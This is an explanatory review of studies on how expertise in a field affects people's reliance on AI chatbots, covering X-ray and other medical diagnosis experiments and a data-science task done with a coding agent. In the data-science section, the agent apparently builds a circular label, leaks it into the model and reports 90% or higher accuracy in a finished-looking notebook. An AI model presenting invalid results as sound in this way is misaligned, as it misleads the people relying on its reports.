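# How knowing a field affects reliance on AI chatbots inside and outside it

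## The claim, and how reliance on AI is measured

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions on almost any subject, and some of their answers are wrong. Whether users notice depends partly on what they already know. A pharmacist may spot a wrong dose immediately but be unable to tell whether the same chatbot is right about a point of tenancy law. According to a popular claim, people catch a chatbot's errors in the subject they know and then believe its answers on subjects they do not know. Many who make the claim call this behavior Gell-Mann amnesia.

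The claim compares the same person in a home field, where they have training or long practice, and in an outside field, where they have little or no training. Tenancy law is an outside field for the pharmacist and a home field for a housing lawyer.

### From newspapers to chatbots

The name comes from *Why Speculate?* (2002), a speech in which the novelist Michael Crichton mostly complained that the news consists of guesses about the future. In passing, he described a reader who opens the newspaper at a story on a familiar subject (physics for Murray Gell-Mann, show business for Crichton) and finds it full of mistakes, sometimes with cause and effect reversed. The reader then turns to the foreign news and reads "as if the rest of the newspaper was somehow more accurate". Crichton found this odd because people soon discount everything a habitual liar tells them, and courts have the maxim *falsus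 in uno, falsus in omnibus* (untruthful in one part, untruthful in all).

Crichton had no evidence for this and was open about it. The speech parodied punditry with "a series of bald assertions", and Crichton admitted to borrowing Gell-Mann's name to make the effect sound more important. No experiment on newspaper readers seems to have tested it since. A forum post, *Is the Gell-Mann effect overrated?*, questions even the first half, because its writer has never had the experience, at least with non-political stories in the better newspapers.

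Bloggers applied the idea to AI. Nielsen, in *The "A" in "AI" Stands For Amnesia*, rewrote Crichton's passage with a chatbot in place of the newspaper. In this version, the user is exasperated by a faulty answer, then opens a new chat and believes the next one. It leaves out Crichton's change of subject, so it is a rather different claim.

The 2026 research paper *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, by Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, presents the effect as a fact about AI users. It says that people who reliably detect errors in their own domains "often continue trusting the same systems in unfamiliar domains", and counts this among the likely irreversible effects of chatbot overuse. Its two references for this claim are a 2025 blog post by Alan Mendelevich, "LLMs as the Ultimate Gell-Mann Amnesia Machines", and a December 2024 Econlib commentary by the economist Scott Sumner, who describes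 no user other than himself.

Sumner had asked a small version of ChatGPT what happens to the oil market when the price rises. The chatbot concluded that consumption would fall, production would rise and the market would stay in balance, which is impossible. Readers soon reported that o1, OpenAI's stronger model at the time, got the question right. Sumner also criticized an essay on inflation by o1, rated it slightly below the level of the *New York Times*, and wrote, "But outside my field, I'm already highly impressed." This is a very good example of what Crichton described, but it is one person's impression of AI systems from 2024, and being impressed by an answer is not the same as acting on it. The commentary also doesn't check any answers from outside economics, so Sumner may have been right to be impressed.

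Weaker versions of the claim are older. *Large Language Models and User Trust* (2024), a paper on healthcare, treats users' expertise as a safeguard against errors and says those without it are liable to mistake fabrications for fact. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly says that non-experts especially may struggle to spot hallucinations, the fluent and plausible but false statements that chatbots produce. Its evidence that users miss such errors is work by Ewa Luger and Abigail Sellen, apparently their 2016 study of conversational agents, which came out six years before ChatGPT. Neither paper covers what experts do outside their own field. *The Impact of AI-Generated Content on Decision Making for Topics Requiring Expertise* (2026) calls the interaction between knowledge of a subject and AI-generated content "unclear", although Ghosh and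 colleagues took it as known that same year.

### Trust, reliance and two kinds of mistake

Trust is how strongly a person believes that the AI will be right or helpful, while reliance is the behaviour of accepting its answer or acting on it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They planted plausible falsehoods in a chatbot's answers, had 77 people use it to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip, and then looked for the falsehoods in the finished work. Some of the people who relied on the chatbot most hesitated and asked it follow-up questions, but still adopted the falsehood. In other experiments, with a chatbot that kept being wrong, people's doubts about its answers did not lower their later reliance on it. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a worse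 measure of reliance than a record of what people did.

Over-reliance means accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. The two need opposite remedies. To reduce both mistakes at once, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested an assistant that gave distrustful users reasons in favour of its answer and trusting users reasons for a rival answer.

Suppose a chatbot gives 20 answers in a user's home field, 16 right and 4 wrong. The user accepts 15 of the right answers and 1 of the wrong ones. In an outside field, the chatbot again gets 16 of 20 right, and the same user accepts all 20. The table sorts the answers using a scheme from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which people judged used-car prices with AI advice.

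| | Home field | Outside field |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted ("correct adherence") | 15 | 16 |
| Right answers rejected ("detrimental override") | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answers accepted ("detrimental adherence") | 1 | 4 |
| Wrong answers rejected ("corrective override") | 3 | 0 |
| Over-reliance | 1 of 4 = 25% | 4 of 4 = 100% |
| Under-reliance | 1 of 16 = 6% | 0 of 16 = 0% |

The over-reliance rate is a share of the occasions when the AI was wrong, and the under-reliance rate is a share of those when it was right. A study that reports only one of them can be very misleading, because a user who rejects every answer has an over-reliance rate of 0% but also rejects the 16 correct answers.

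The user in the table may have an accurate view of the chatbot's reliability in both fields. Calibration is the match between how reliable a person thinks the AI is and how reliable it actually is, so anyone who expects this chatbot to be right about 80% of the time is well calibrated. Discrimination is the ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI models judging their own answers, since a model can estimate its average error rate correctly without being able to identify which answers are wrong.

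The usual score for discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Perfect discrimination scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. When the user only accepts or rejects answers, the score is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Inside their field, the user accepts 94% of the right answers and rejects 75% of the wrong ones, which comes to 0.84. Outside it, the user accepts every answer, right or wrong, and the score is 0.5. For comparison, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* gives language models scores mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 when their own confidence is used to separate right from wrong answers to realistic factual questions.

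Accepting every answer can be sensible for a user who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. If the user became wary and rejected 4 of the 20 outside answers at random, on average 3.2 of the rejected answers would be right and 0.8 wrong. Over-reliance would fall from 100% to 80%, but under-reliance would rise from 0% to 20%, and the user would be worse off unless there was a better source to turn to. Over-reliance of 100% in an outside field therefore does not prove that anyone has forgotten anything.

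Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people judge a language model's answers when they have little knowledge to draw on. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which the researchers treated as its confidence. They showed people the question and the model's explanation, without that number, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. In the paper's hypothetical example, the model's confidence in its answer is 0.46, while a person who reads its confident explanation gives the answer a 0.95 chance of being right. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely the model's confidence and people's confidence match the model's true accuracy, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well the model and people separate right answers from wrong ones.

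The 301 participants tended to overestimate the accuracy of the answers. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers had the explanations open with wording that matched the model's confidence. UC Irvine (2025) gave the example "I am not sure the answer is A" when the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are now old, and they answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly because the researchers had picked questions across the whole range of model confidence. More important for the claim about experts, Steyvers and colleagues expected most participants to lack expertise in the questions, so the study covers reliance outside people's fields but does not compare it with reliance inside them.

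### Three claims in one

Gell-Mann amnesia, applied to chatbots, bundles together three statements that could be true or false separately:

1. Experts detect more of the AI's errors in their home field than they do elsewhere.
2. People over-rely on the AI in outside fields.
3. The errors that people see at home do not lower their trust or reliance outside.

The 20-answer example shows both better error detection inside a person's field and over-reliance outside it. Both happen because people know more about some subjects than others, and neither involves amnesia. The amnesia claim is about transfer, which means a change in trust or reliance in one field caused by experience of the AI in another. Testing it requires observing the same person before and after that experience.

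An experiment that covered all of this would recruit people with a known home field and a known outside field, and give them an AI whose accuracy in both was fixed in advance. Participants would first accept or reject its answers in the outside field. Next they would use it in their home field, where it made errors they could catch. Then they would return to the outside field with new questions. A second group would get an error-free AI in their home field, because reliance may change with practice alone. If over-reliance in the outside field stayed at 100% in both groups, that would be amnesia in Crichton's sense. A fall to 50% in the first group would be transfer, but the experimenters would also have to check under-reliance. If that had risen to 50%, participants would have become warier without getting better at identifying errors.

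The experimenters would also have to decide whether to give ground-truth feedback, which tells people the correct answer after they have chosen whether to follow the AI. Experts can partly do without this feedback in their own field, but most people have no other way to discover a mistake when they are outside theirs. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) points out that in many fields where AI systems give advice, such feedback comes late or never.

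Nobody appears to have published a study with this full design. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) come closest in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They had 240 people work with one simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures, and scripted its outputs to fix its accuracy in each task. Participants estimated that accuracy as they went along, and each decided 30 times whether to accept the AI's output or act on their own.

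Within a task, people revised their estimates in the right direction, but at about half the rate prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Their decisions to accept or refuse mostly followed their estimates. When someone's estimate at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their starting estimate in the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Taken at face value, this means that errors that lowered an estimate by 30 points in one task would lower the starting estimate in the next by 9 to 12 points. That may overstate the carryover, because the link could also arise if some people are optimistic about AI in every task. Ruling this out requires a measurement in the outside field before the errors occur. Biswas and colleagues also did not compare home fields with outside ones, so an expert's annoyance at a bad answer in the home field might carry over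 to other fields more or less than their figures suggest.

The opposite of Gell-Mann amnesia is also conceivable. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study with 192 participants, examines how experiencing hallucinations affects people's trust in language models and their use of them, and describes trust as something users adjust to the context. A user who adjusts in this way might catch a few errors in their own field and resolve never to trust the chatbot on unfamiliar subjects, where errors are harder to catch.

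Researchers and commentators also differ on which behaviour would be a mistake. Crichton assumed that errors on one page of a newspaper should lower a reader's trust in the next. Biswas and colleagues expect a rational user to start afresh with each task, since a general-purpose AI may do well at one and badly at another. The answer depends on how closely an AI's accuracy in one field tracks its accuracy in another. Where the connection is loose, a user who gets a bad answer in their own field can remember it and still reasonably trust the AI in other fields.

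### Expertise in what, and on whose word

"Expert" can mean someone who knows the field or someone who knows AI, and a person can be one without being the other. *Co-Construction Blindness and Asymmetric Epistemic Vulnerability in Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that programmers and executives confidently apply real expertise to a system whose workings that expertise does not explain. Findings on the effects of knowing about AI conflict. Futurism reported on a study in the *Journal of Marketing* in which people who knew more about AI trusted it less, but in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people with higher AI literacy began with higher estimates of the AI's accuracy. These findings may conflict only because the first concerns general trust in AI and the second concerns the accuracy of one system. A study that groups both kinds of expert together cannot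 show which kind of knowledge affected its results. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* measures them separately, with one question about used-car prices and three about AI.

That question about cars asks people to rate their familiarity with assessing prices from 1 to 5. Such self-reports are common. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) asks how much people have studied physics, logic, probability theory, ethics and public policy. The top category covers anyone with a college major or a professional background, so it includes both a physicist and someone who last opened a physics book at the end of a degree thirty years ago. Professional status is a third measure, and *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* assumes only that professionals also tend to see themselves as experts.

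According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, people tend to rate themselves slightly above average, and the tendency is stronger among those who score low on cognitive tests. If the same holds for knowledge of a field, a group of self-declared experts will include a fair number of people who know little, and their failures to catch the AI's errors will lower the group's score. An experiment that uses self-ratings could then find no benefit from expertise, even though a short test of the subject, given before participants used the AI, would have revealed one.

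## Doctors given the same AI advice inside and outside their specialty

A doctor's specialty is a more reliable measure of expertise than a self-rating because it reflects years of supervised training in particular kinds of problems. Doctors from different specialties also see some of the same problems. For example, radiologists and doctors in internal and emergency medicine all read chest X-rays often, but radiologists have more training in reading them. Researchers can give both groups the same X-rays and the same AI advice, some of it wrong, and count how many doctors in each group accept the wrong advice.

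### The X-ray experiment of 2021

Before ChatGPT appeared, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (*Do as AI say*, 2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine in the United States and Canada. Each doctor diagnosed the same eight patients from a chest X-ray and a short history, along with a suggested diagnosis and supporting written findings. The suggestion was right for six patients and wrong for two, chosen at random.

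Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from CHEST-AI, a fictional deep-learning model said to perform on par with experts. They told the rest that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, described as an experienced radiologist with an equally good record. Any difference between the two conditions is therefore a reaction to the label. The doctors rated the advice from 1 to 7 on agreement, usefulness, trust and willingness to consult the same source again, and the researchers averaged these scores into a quality rating. The doctors also accepted the suggested diagnosis, accepted it with a slight modification, or rejected it and wrote their own.

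Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI rather than a colleague. The other doctors rated it 0.22 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The label made no significant difference to either group's diagnoses, so radiologists followed the AI's advice about as often as a colleague's despite rating it lower. Gaube and colleagues were surprised by this and suggested that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings did not reflect what the doctors thought.

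Radiologists were 40 percentage points less accurate with wrong advice than with right advice, and the other doctors were 38 points less accurate. Every doctor saw exactly two wrong suggestions, so the approximate acceptance rates in the table follow from the shares who accepted both or neither.

| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in rating when the label said AI | 0.53 | 0.22 (not significant) |
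| Drop in rating when the advice was wrong | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Doctors who accepted both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 42% |
| Doctors who rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 17% |
| Right diagnoses accepted | about 90% | about 75% |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted (over-reliance) | about 50% | about 62% |

Expertise helped doctors a good deal in telling right advice from wrong. Radiologists accepted right diagnoses about 40 points more often than wrong ones, while for the other doctors the difference was only about 13 points. On the discrimination score, where guessing gives 0.5, the radiologists reach about 0.70 and the others about 0.57. Radiologists still accepted half of the wrong diagnoses in their own field. The similar losses of 40 and 38 points are a poor measure of how much expertise helped, because a doctor who accepted everything would lose 100 points and one who tossed a coin would lose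 none, although neither can tell good advice from bad.

It is hard to tell how much of this the advice caused, because no group worked without advice. The researchers included cases that test known weaknesses in reading X-rays, such as disease hidden behind the heart, and some doctors would have got those wrong on their own. The scoring was also generous, since any rejection of a wrong diagnosis counted as correct, even if the doctor's alternative was wrong too.

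### Rating advice lower and detecting its errors

The radiologists were harsher judges than the other doctors in two ways. They marked down everything labelled as AI advice, which requires no knowledge of X-rays. They also rated wrong advice 1.00 lower than right advice, compared with a difference of 0.40 among the other doctors, and making that distinction does require knowledge of X-rays.

The evidence for the radiologists' better detection is also stronger than the evidence that they minded the AI label more. Gaube and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, which leaves open whether radiologists minded the label more than the others did. Going by the published standard errors, the gap in the label's effect (0.53 versus 0.22) is only 1.4 times its standard error, short of the usual threshold of about 2. The gap in detection (1.00 versus 0.40) is 3.5 times its standard error.

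A follow-up did not find this dislike of the AI label. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) showed the same X-rays to 106 radiologists and 117 other doctors, this time with advice that was always right. Radiologists rated advice labeled as AI 0.02 points higher than advice labeled as human, and the other doctors rated it 0.04 points lower.

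One possible reason is that nobody in the follow-up had seen the AI make a mistake. Identical correct advice was rated 4.96 in the experiment with errors and 5.28 in the one without when it was attributed to an AI, and 5.28 and 5.26 when it was attributed to a human. The errors may therefore have lowered doctors' ratings of the AI's correct advice but not the human's. This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison pools both groups of doctors and uses samples recruited two years apart. Doctors accepted the correct advice at similar rates in the two experiments, which again suggests a change in trust without a clear change in reliance.

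Doctors can also be more reluctant to follow an AI without being better at spotting its mistakes. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), doctors diagnosed ear diseases from images and then saw the output of an image-reading AI, which was not a chatbot. When the AI disagreed with their first diagnosis, professors of otology accepted its answer 66% of the time, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. When professors rejected the AI's answer, their final diagnosis was right in 11 of 26 cases, compared with 14 of 30 for senior residents and 8 of 48 for junior residents. Experience therefore improved judgement between junior and senior residents, but not between senior residents and professors. The numbers are small, and professors and residents probably disagreed with the AI on different cases.

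### Deliberately wrong advice from a language model

The X-ray experiment used invented advice, which the doctors could not avoid seeing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with a real chatbot that doctors could ignore. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. For a random half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

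Three assessors scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9% and those given flawed advice 73.3%, a loss of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, an adjusted loss of 18.3 points. These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, the loss on them was about twice as large, or 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss may have been even larger among doctors who read the errors.

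Wrong advice still affected these doctors even though all 44 had taken the course, and without an untrained group the trial cannot show whether the course helped. The trial also randomised the advice but not the specialty, so it shows how much wrong advice worsens doctors' performance in general, but not whether specialists in the relevant disease would have been affected less.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) provides some evidence on professional training, from an experiment with a diagnostic AI that was not a language model. Unlike the X-ray experiment, it also measured clinicians' accuracy without AI. When the AI was inaccurate, clinicians were right 63% of the time alone and 53% with the AI. Physicians' accuracy fell from 64% to 58%, while that of advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners) fell from 68% to 45%. Familiarity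 with AI made almost no difference, as accuracy fell by 9 points among clinicians with experience of AI and 10 points among those without. These results fit the idea that knowledge of medicine protects people better than knowledge of AI, but the support is weak because the plausible range for advanced practice providers' accuracy with AI runs from 22% to 70%.

An older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion*, compared radiologists with different levels of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the AI seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were correct, the inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists did almost equally well, rating 80%, 81% and 82% of mammograms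 correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, those shares fell to 20%, 25% and 46%.

Expertise does not always reduce the harm from computer aids. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* summarises a 2013 analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of 50 professionals who read 180 mammograms with and without an early computer aid. With the aid, the 44 weaker readers' detection rate for relatively easy cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points. The six best readers had more skill to lose, and their detection rate for difficult cancers fell by 14.5 percentage points, though six is a small sample.

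### Specialists with chatbots in their home field

Newer studies show how specialists react to a language model's own mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw an answer from a system built on the language model Llama 4 Scout, with extracts from the sources it cited, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

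In 48 cases within their own specialty, doctors had the right answer and the system had a wrong one. The doctors kept their answer in 31 of these cases (65%) and gave it up in the other 17. Their choice seemed to depend heavily on the citations. They kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the sources supported the wrong one, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one source did. However, Chanda and colleagues did not control how convincing the sources were, and the doctors judged the sources after seeing the system's answer. Some doctors may already have been inclined to accept that answer and therefore judged the sources more favorably.

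This 65% is not comparable with the radiologists' 50% in the X-ray experiment, because it counts only doctors who had already found the right answer and committed to it before seeing the advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI if they saw its recommendation first.

The format of a chatbot's answer can matter more than the reader's specialty. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a model now several generations old. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis gave the same answer in 25% to 31% of cases, and those who saw step-by-step reasoning did so in 30%. Among those who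 saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, the figure was 63% to 80% when the first one was wrong. The ranked list therefore raised agreement among radiologists by 30 points or more, while radiologists and other doctors differed by about 12 points in the X-ray experiment. Part of the gap between formats may come from the cases, because GPT-4 did not make the same mistakes in every format.

Two studies compared specialists with non-specialists. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 14 haematologists and 14 other doctors each diagnosed five rare blood diseases, before and after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1. The non-specialists improved significantly and the haematologists did not, mainly because the haematologists' initial diagnoses were much better. After learning the true diagnosis, all the groups found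 the chatbot's output about equally useful, so specialists do not always have a lower opinion of AI than other doctors. Doctors rarely improved when the correct diagnosis was missing from the chatbot's list. This is weaker evidence of harm than it may seem, because the analysis grouped unchanged answers with worse ones, and a list without the right diagnosis could hardly have helped.

In *ChatGPT in the diagnosis and management of complex polyneuropathies* (2026), neurologists who did not specialise in these nerve disorders changed 21.8% of their responses after reading ChatGPT-4o's output, while specialists changed 9.1%. The non-specialists' accuracy on the leading diagnosis rose only from 63% to 65.4%. The specialists may have changed fewer responses because they were good at spotting wrong advice, because they were stubborn, or because they were already right. To tell these explanations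 apart, researchers would have to split the changed responses by whether ChatGPT was right, and relatively few medical studies do this. A review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), found thirteen that did. Wrong advice often lowered performance in these studies, and the review cites two studies in which experts were less likely to follow it.

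### Whether the difference is due to expertise

Radiologists and internists differ in more than their ability to read an X-ray. People who choose radiology may be more cautious or more critical to begin with. Internists often act on findings that radiologists have written, so they are used to accepting such findings, while radiologists are used to producing them. The radiologists in the 2021 experiment also had more years of practice on average (7.2, against 3.8 in internal medicine and 6.0 in emergency medicine). No doctor was tested both inside and outside their specialty, so these differences, as well as skill, could explain the results.

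Emergency doctors see plenty of chest X-rays, so the 2021 experiment compares strong expertise with moderate expertise. A pharmacist with a question about tenancy law knows far less about the subject than an emergency doctor knows about X-rays. The difference in over-reliance between an expert and a real outsider could therefore be much larger than 12 points.

A better design would have radiologists and kidney specialists each judge AI advice on both chest X-rays and kidney disease, with the same share of errors in each. If knowledge of the field is what matters, each group should accept fewer wrong answers in its own specialty. If radiologists are simply warier, they should accept fewer wrong answers than kidney specialists in both. Even this design would test only detection and over-reliance, not transfer between specialties.

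Existing data may allow a rough version of this comparison. The radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues all read the same 20 cases, and many had a subspecialty, such as neuroradiology, that matched only some of them. The published analysis compares the answer formats among subspecialists on their matching cases, and among general radiologists on all 20. A new analysis could test whether the same neuroradiologist accepted more of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about the abdomen than about the brain. Comparing each doctor's own responses would hold temperament and general habits constant. The contrast would be mild, because general radiology textbooks cover 80% of the cases. There would also be few wrong diagnoses to study, since GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format.

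## Professionals using AI for data science they were not trained in

The doctors in these experiments judged diagnoses, which they all had some training in making. AI agents let people work much further from what they know. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, for instance by writing a program, running it and fixing errors. With an agent, a designer who has never built a statistical model can produce one in half an hour, even if they can't tell whether it is any good.

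### How often people use AI for other people's jobs

The best available estimate of how often people use AI for tasks from other occupations comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) analyzed a sample of over 800,000 work-related ChatGPT messages from American users in eight groups of occupations. An AI model matched each message to a task in the US Department of Labor's database of jobs. Most messages (61.5%) concerned tasks common to most jobs, such as writing emails, while 21.8% concerned the user's own occupation and 16.8% concerned a different one. Of the messages specific to an occupation, 43.5% concerned one other than the user's. That share was 75% among designers and 77% among customer-experience staff.

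These figures are a rough guide to how much people use AI in outside fields. A salesperson who calculates financial data is doing a finance task but may have done it for years. A lawyer who asks about an unfamiliar branch of law has left their home field but not their occupation. Chin and Richmond also counted messages rather than hours or projects, and could not see how good the answers were or whether anyone used them.

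### A hiring task with a missing column

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company do the same data-science task with the same AI agent. The group had five data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers. The task came from a take-home test that a major US software company had used in hiring data scientists. Job applicants had several days to complete it without AI, while the participants had 30 minutes with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Participants thought aloud as they worked and afterwards answered questions about what they had made.

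Participants had to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company, using data on how employees spend their working week, such as their hours in meetings. A model learns to make such predictions from past cases in which the outcome, called the label, is known. The data had no label because it did not show who had left. The instructions pointed this out and told participants to construct or simulate one.

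In pilot tests, Ma and colleagues found that when someone simply gives the agent the instructions, it makes up a label from some of the variables in the data, then trains a model to predict that label from the same variables. This is label leakage, where the model's inputs reveal the answer it is supposed to predict.

A made-up example with eight employees shows the problem. The agent labels anyone who works more than 10 hours a week in the evenings as a leaver, then trains a model that uses everyone's evening hours as an input.

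| Employee | Evening hours | Label from the agent's rule | Model's prediction | What really happened (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | Leaves | Leaves | Stayed |
| B | 12 | Leaves | Leaves | Left |
| C | 11 | Leaves | Leaves | Stayed |
| D | 9 | Stays | Stays | Left |
| E | 7 | Stays | Stays | Stayed |
| F | 4 | Stays | Stays | Left |
| G | 3 | Stays | Stays | Stayed |
| H | 2 | Stays | Stays | Stayed |

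The predictions match the labels for all eight employees, so the agent reports an accuracy of 100%. But the model has only learned the agent's own rule. It is right about what really happened to only four of the eight, while guessing that everybody stays would have been right for five. Nobody can work this out from the data because it doesn't include the last column.

The usual safeguard, testing a model on people it has not seen before, doesn't help here because the same rule also produced the new people's labels. In the pilot tests, the agent's models typically had a reported accuracy of 90% or more, in a notebook (a document that combines code, results and commentary) that looked finished.

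No participant could have measured how accurately a model would predict real departures. In a good notebook, the participant would explain that the results showed only how such a model might work, and that the company needed real personnel records before trusting it. The participant would also keep the variables that defined the label out of the model's inputs, or use data from earlier weeks to predict a label for a later week.

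### What expertise changed

Ma and colleagues measured expertise with a questionnaire covering seven data-science skills. For each skill, participants reported their years of experience, their confidence, and how often they used it with and without AI. The researchers then split participants into eight experts and twelve novices at the widest gap in the scores. The experts were the study's five data scientists, along with two product managers and one engineer. Eleven of the twelve novices had spent at least three years in their current job, so they were novices only at data science.

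The researchers scored each notebook for completeness (whether it contained everything the instructions asked for) and validity (how well participants handled the missing label, the leakage and the evaluation). They scored understanding separately, based on whether participants could explain the model they had just produced.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Average understanding score | 51% | 22% |
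| Could explain which variables the model used | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Recognized the circularity | 2 | 0 |
| Average validity score | 59% | 50% |
| Trained models with label leakage | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |
| Ran the whole analysis and showed example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |

The experts scored 29 points higher than the novices on average for understanding their work. Three of the eight experts scored zero, so the other five averaged about 82%. No novice scored above 60%. Because the experts' scores varied so much, the gap between the groups is only about 1.7 times its standard error, going by the published figures, so chance could explain it.

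Experts and novices differed less in their notebooks than in their understanding scores. Handing in a leaky model without noticing the leak is a form of over-reliance, and it happened with 67% of the experts' models and 78% of the novices'. The 11-point gap is close to the one between radiologists and other doctors reading X-rays, but one more leaky model among the experts would have reversed it. Two novices' models had no leakage even though no novice recognized the circularity, so a person can produce a sound notebook without knowing why it is sound.

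The two people who saw the problem were both data scientists by profession. Three other data scientists missed it, as did the three experts with other jobs. The difference between two out of five and none out of three is too small to show that professional training predicts who can catch an AI's errors better than self-ratings do.

### Why three experts understood nothing

The experts with low scores left nearly everything to the agent. One data scientist with over ten years in the job handed the work to three subagents (agents that the first one directs), didn't monitor them, and ran out of time before reviewing the result. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," the participant said, describing this as a normal way of working. People who know a field can miss errors they are able to recognize because they don't check for them, as lawyers who file invented citations also show.

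Participants who delegated more to the agent tended to complete more of the task but understand their work less. Two researchers rated each session on a five-point scale, from the agent doing everything to the human being fully involved. Human involvement had a correlation of 0.73 with understanding (1 would be a perfect match) and −0.59 with how complete the notebook was. The seven people who understood their work best completed 30% of the task on average, compared with 76% for the other eleven whose understanding could be scored. One data scientist answered all the understanding questions correctly but had finished only an eighth of the notebook, while two designers handed in complete notebooks and could explain nothing about them.

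Overall, the novices' notebooks were 14.6 percentage points more complete than the experts'. A manager who judged the notebooks by whether they looked finished would have preferred the novices'. The time limit probably explains some of the gap, because checking takes time and the original test allowed days. With a whole afternoon, the careful experts might have caught up. The novices could have used the extra time to ask questions, but one designer who spent the entire session asking them built almost nothing and could not recall the specifics afterwards.

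Novices checked the work by asking the agent to review it or by reading it themselves. Two of them relied on the agent, either having agents criticize each other or asking whether the notebook met all the requirements. Both ended up with complete notebooks, but neither noticed the leakage. Another designer read the output closely and said, "cannot really pick out issues, but I will keep reading". The AI model that Ma and colleagues used for preliminary grading also sometimes missed the leakage, and human graders had to correct those errors.

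A second exercise showed that people can miss defects even when they are looking for them. All 20 participants spent another 30 minutes without AI, criticizing a plan and a notebook in which the researchers had planted eight defects. Most of the defects visible in the text were easy to spot. For example, 70% of participants objected to a step that removed everyone who didn't use a product from an analysis of who used it. But the notebook also reported correlations of almost exactly zero, such as −0.005, followed by an explanation of what a negative correlation would mean. None of the participants, including the data scientists, noticed this problem, which a reader can catch only by comparing the sentence with the number beside it.

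### Trust without better work

Before the task, participants rated how much they trusted AI with data analysis and how comfortable they were delegating work to it. Those who trusted it more were more confident afterwards that their output was good (correlation of 0.68). They also enjoyed the task more and were more satisfied with how they had used AI, but their notebooks were not significantly more complete or valid.

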